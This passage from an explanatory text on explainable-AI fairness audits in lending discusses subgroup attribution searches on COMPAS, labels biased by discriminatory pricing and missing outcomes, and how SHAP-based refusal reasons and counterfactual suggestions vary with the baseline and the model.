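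$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_x g(x)\,\phi_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \phi_j(x)\right|$$

where $g(x)$ is between 0 and 1 and states how far a person belongs to the subgroup, $|g|$ is the sum of these memberships, and $n$ is the number of people. The measure is the difference between the feature's mean attribution in the subgroup and its mean attribution in the whole dataset. Instead of trying every subgroup, the algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier to select people whose attributions make this difference large, with penalties if the subgroup becomes too big or too small.

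Chang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets, none of which concerned loans. The best-known, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants. There, the algorithm identified a subgroup for which the number of prior offences was much more important. This subgroup was defined largely by being a Native American or African American man and made up about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy was about 1% lower for the subgroup, and its false-positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false-positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the feature for everyone, instead of training a separate model, reduced the disparity moderately but made the model noticeably less accurate.

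The separate model is the most useful part of this case because it directly tests whether the subgroup needs different treatment, which the high importance alone couldn't show. In a linear model, a feature's mean SHAP value in a subgroup depends only on its coefficient and on how far the subgroup's average is from the overall average. In the lending example, income has a mean attribution of 1 in group A and −1 in group B, while another 10,000 euros adds 2 points for everyone. The search could select group B for its unusual incomes even though the model applies the same rule to both groups.

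Chang and colleagues also tested a version that avoids this problem. It fits a linear regression within the subgroup and compares the coefficients with those for the whole dataset. This comes closer to Dwork's concern, because a coefficient describes how a feature relates to the outcome rather than how common the feature's values are.

Some of the reported differences sound larger than they are. In one result, obtained with LIME on a census dataset, age was 225 times as important in a subgroup as in the population. Age's average importance in the population was only −0.0007, so almost any subgroup with a clear effect would have a huge ratio. The absolute difference of about 0.11 is more informative.

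The subgroups that Chang and colleagues found often had different error rates or approval-like outcomes, but not always worse ones. In one COMPAS subgroup, the false-positive rate was 40 percentage points higher than average, and in another it was 7 points lower. The researchers describe their method as an aid to investigation, not proof of bias. An auditor who already knows which fairness metric matters can answer the question about outcomes directly by searching for the subgroup with the worst value of that metric. Chang and colleagues also ran such a search for false positives, and the subgroups it found had less unusual feature importance than those from their own method.

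### Unfair labels

A model can predict its labels accurately and still be unfair if past discrimination affected the labels. Blattner and colleagues describe an argument that advocacy groups make about default records. Suppose lenders charged minority borrowers an extra 5% for the same risk. Some borrowers who would have repaid at the ordinary price would default because of the higher payments. A model trained on these records would predict higher risk for the group, and lenders could use its predictions to justify high prices again.

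In the training data, 21% of minority applicants and 11% of white applicants with a known outcome defaulted. Attribution could show which features carry this difference into the predictions, but not how much of the difference was caused by unfair loan prices. To estimate that, a researcher could compare the default rates of borrowers who had similar finances but paid different prices. Fairness metrics based on errors have the same limitation as the model because they treat the recorded outcomes as correct, even if unfair prices caused some of the defaults.

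Missing labels are another problem. Of the 312,715 applicants in the training data, 142,033 had no recorded outcome because lenders had rejected them. The companies that built their own models left these applicants out. If lenders had held one group to a stricter standard, its approved members would be unusually safe borrowers, and their records would make the group look less risky than it was. The bias could therefore go in either direction. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay.

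### Reasons for refused applicants

US lenders also use attribution to write refusal notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. A similar duty applies to a lender that offers worse terms because of a credit report. Blattner and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that lenders could choose how to find the reasons and didn't have to say whether a value was too high or too low, and that the rules discouraged giving more than four reasons. The rules may have changed since then.

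The freedom to choose a method matters because correct calculations with different baselines can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant in the income example has an income of 2 and a tenure of 1 year. If the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 2.5 and a tenure of 3 years, the attributions are −1 for income and −2 for tenure, so short tenure is the main reason. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, who has an income of 4 and also a tenure of 3 years, the attributions are −4 for income and −2 for tenure, so low income is the main reason.

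The reasons also depend on the model. For the same refused applicants, tools that used raw SHAP values listed four drivers for XGBoost and four for the large neural network. On average, only 1.2 of the four matched. For tools that used absolute SHAP values, the average was about 0.5. An applicant refused by two lenders with similarly accurate models could therefore receive mostly different reasons.

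Some tools in the evaluation identified features related to the refusals. Other applicants with similar values for these features were also likely to be refused, and improving the features lowered the predicted risk more than improving random ones. Other tools did no better than chance. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some features, so the researchers couldn't test whether the results could be turned into the plain-language reasons on a notice.

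Applicants may also want to know how to get approved. The researchers asked the tools for changes that would lead to approval within a year, preferably no more than four, and ran the models on the results:

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Share of refused applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
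| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. More than a quarter of these were larger than any one-year change in the data. The least successful tool proposed four changes and got 7% approved. The researchers chose refused applicants at random, so some were far from the approval threshold and may have had no realistic way to be approved within a year.

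For more than a third of the applicants refused by the two large models, the reasons for refusal and the proposed changes had no feature in common. The applicant with an income of 2 and a tenure of 1 shows how this can happen. Short tenure is the main reason this applicant scores lower than the average applicant. But waiting a year adds only 1 point, while earning another 10,000 euros adds 2.
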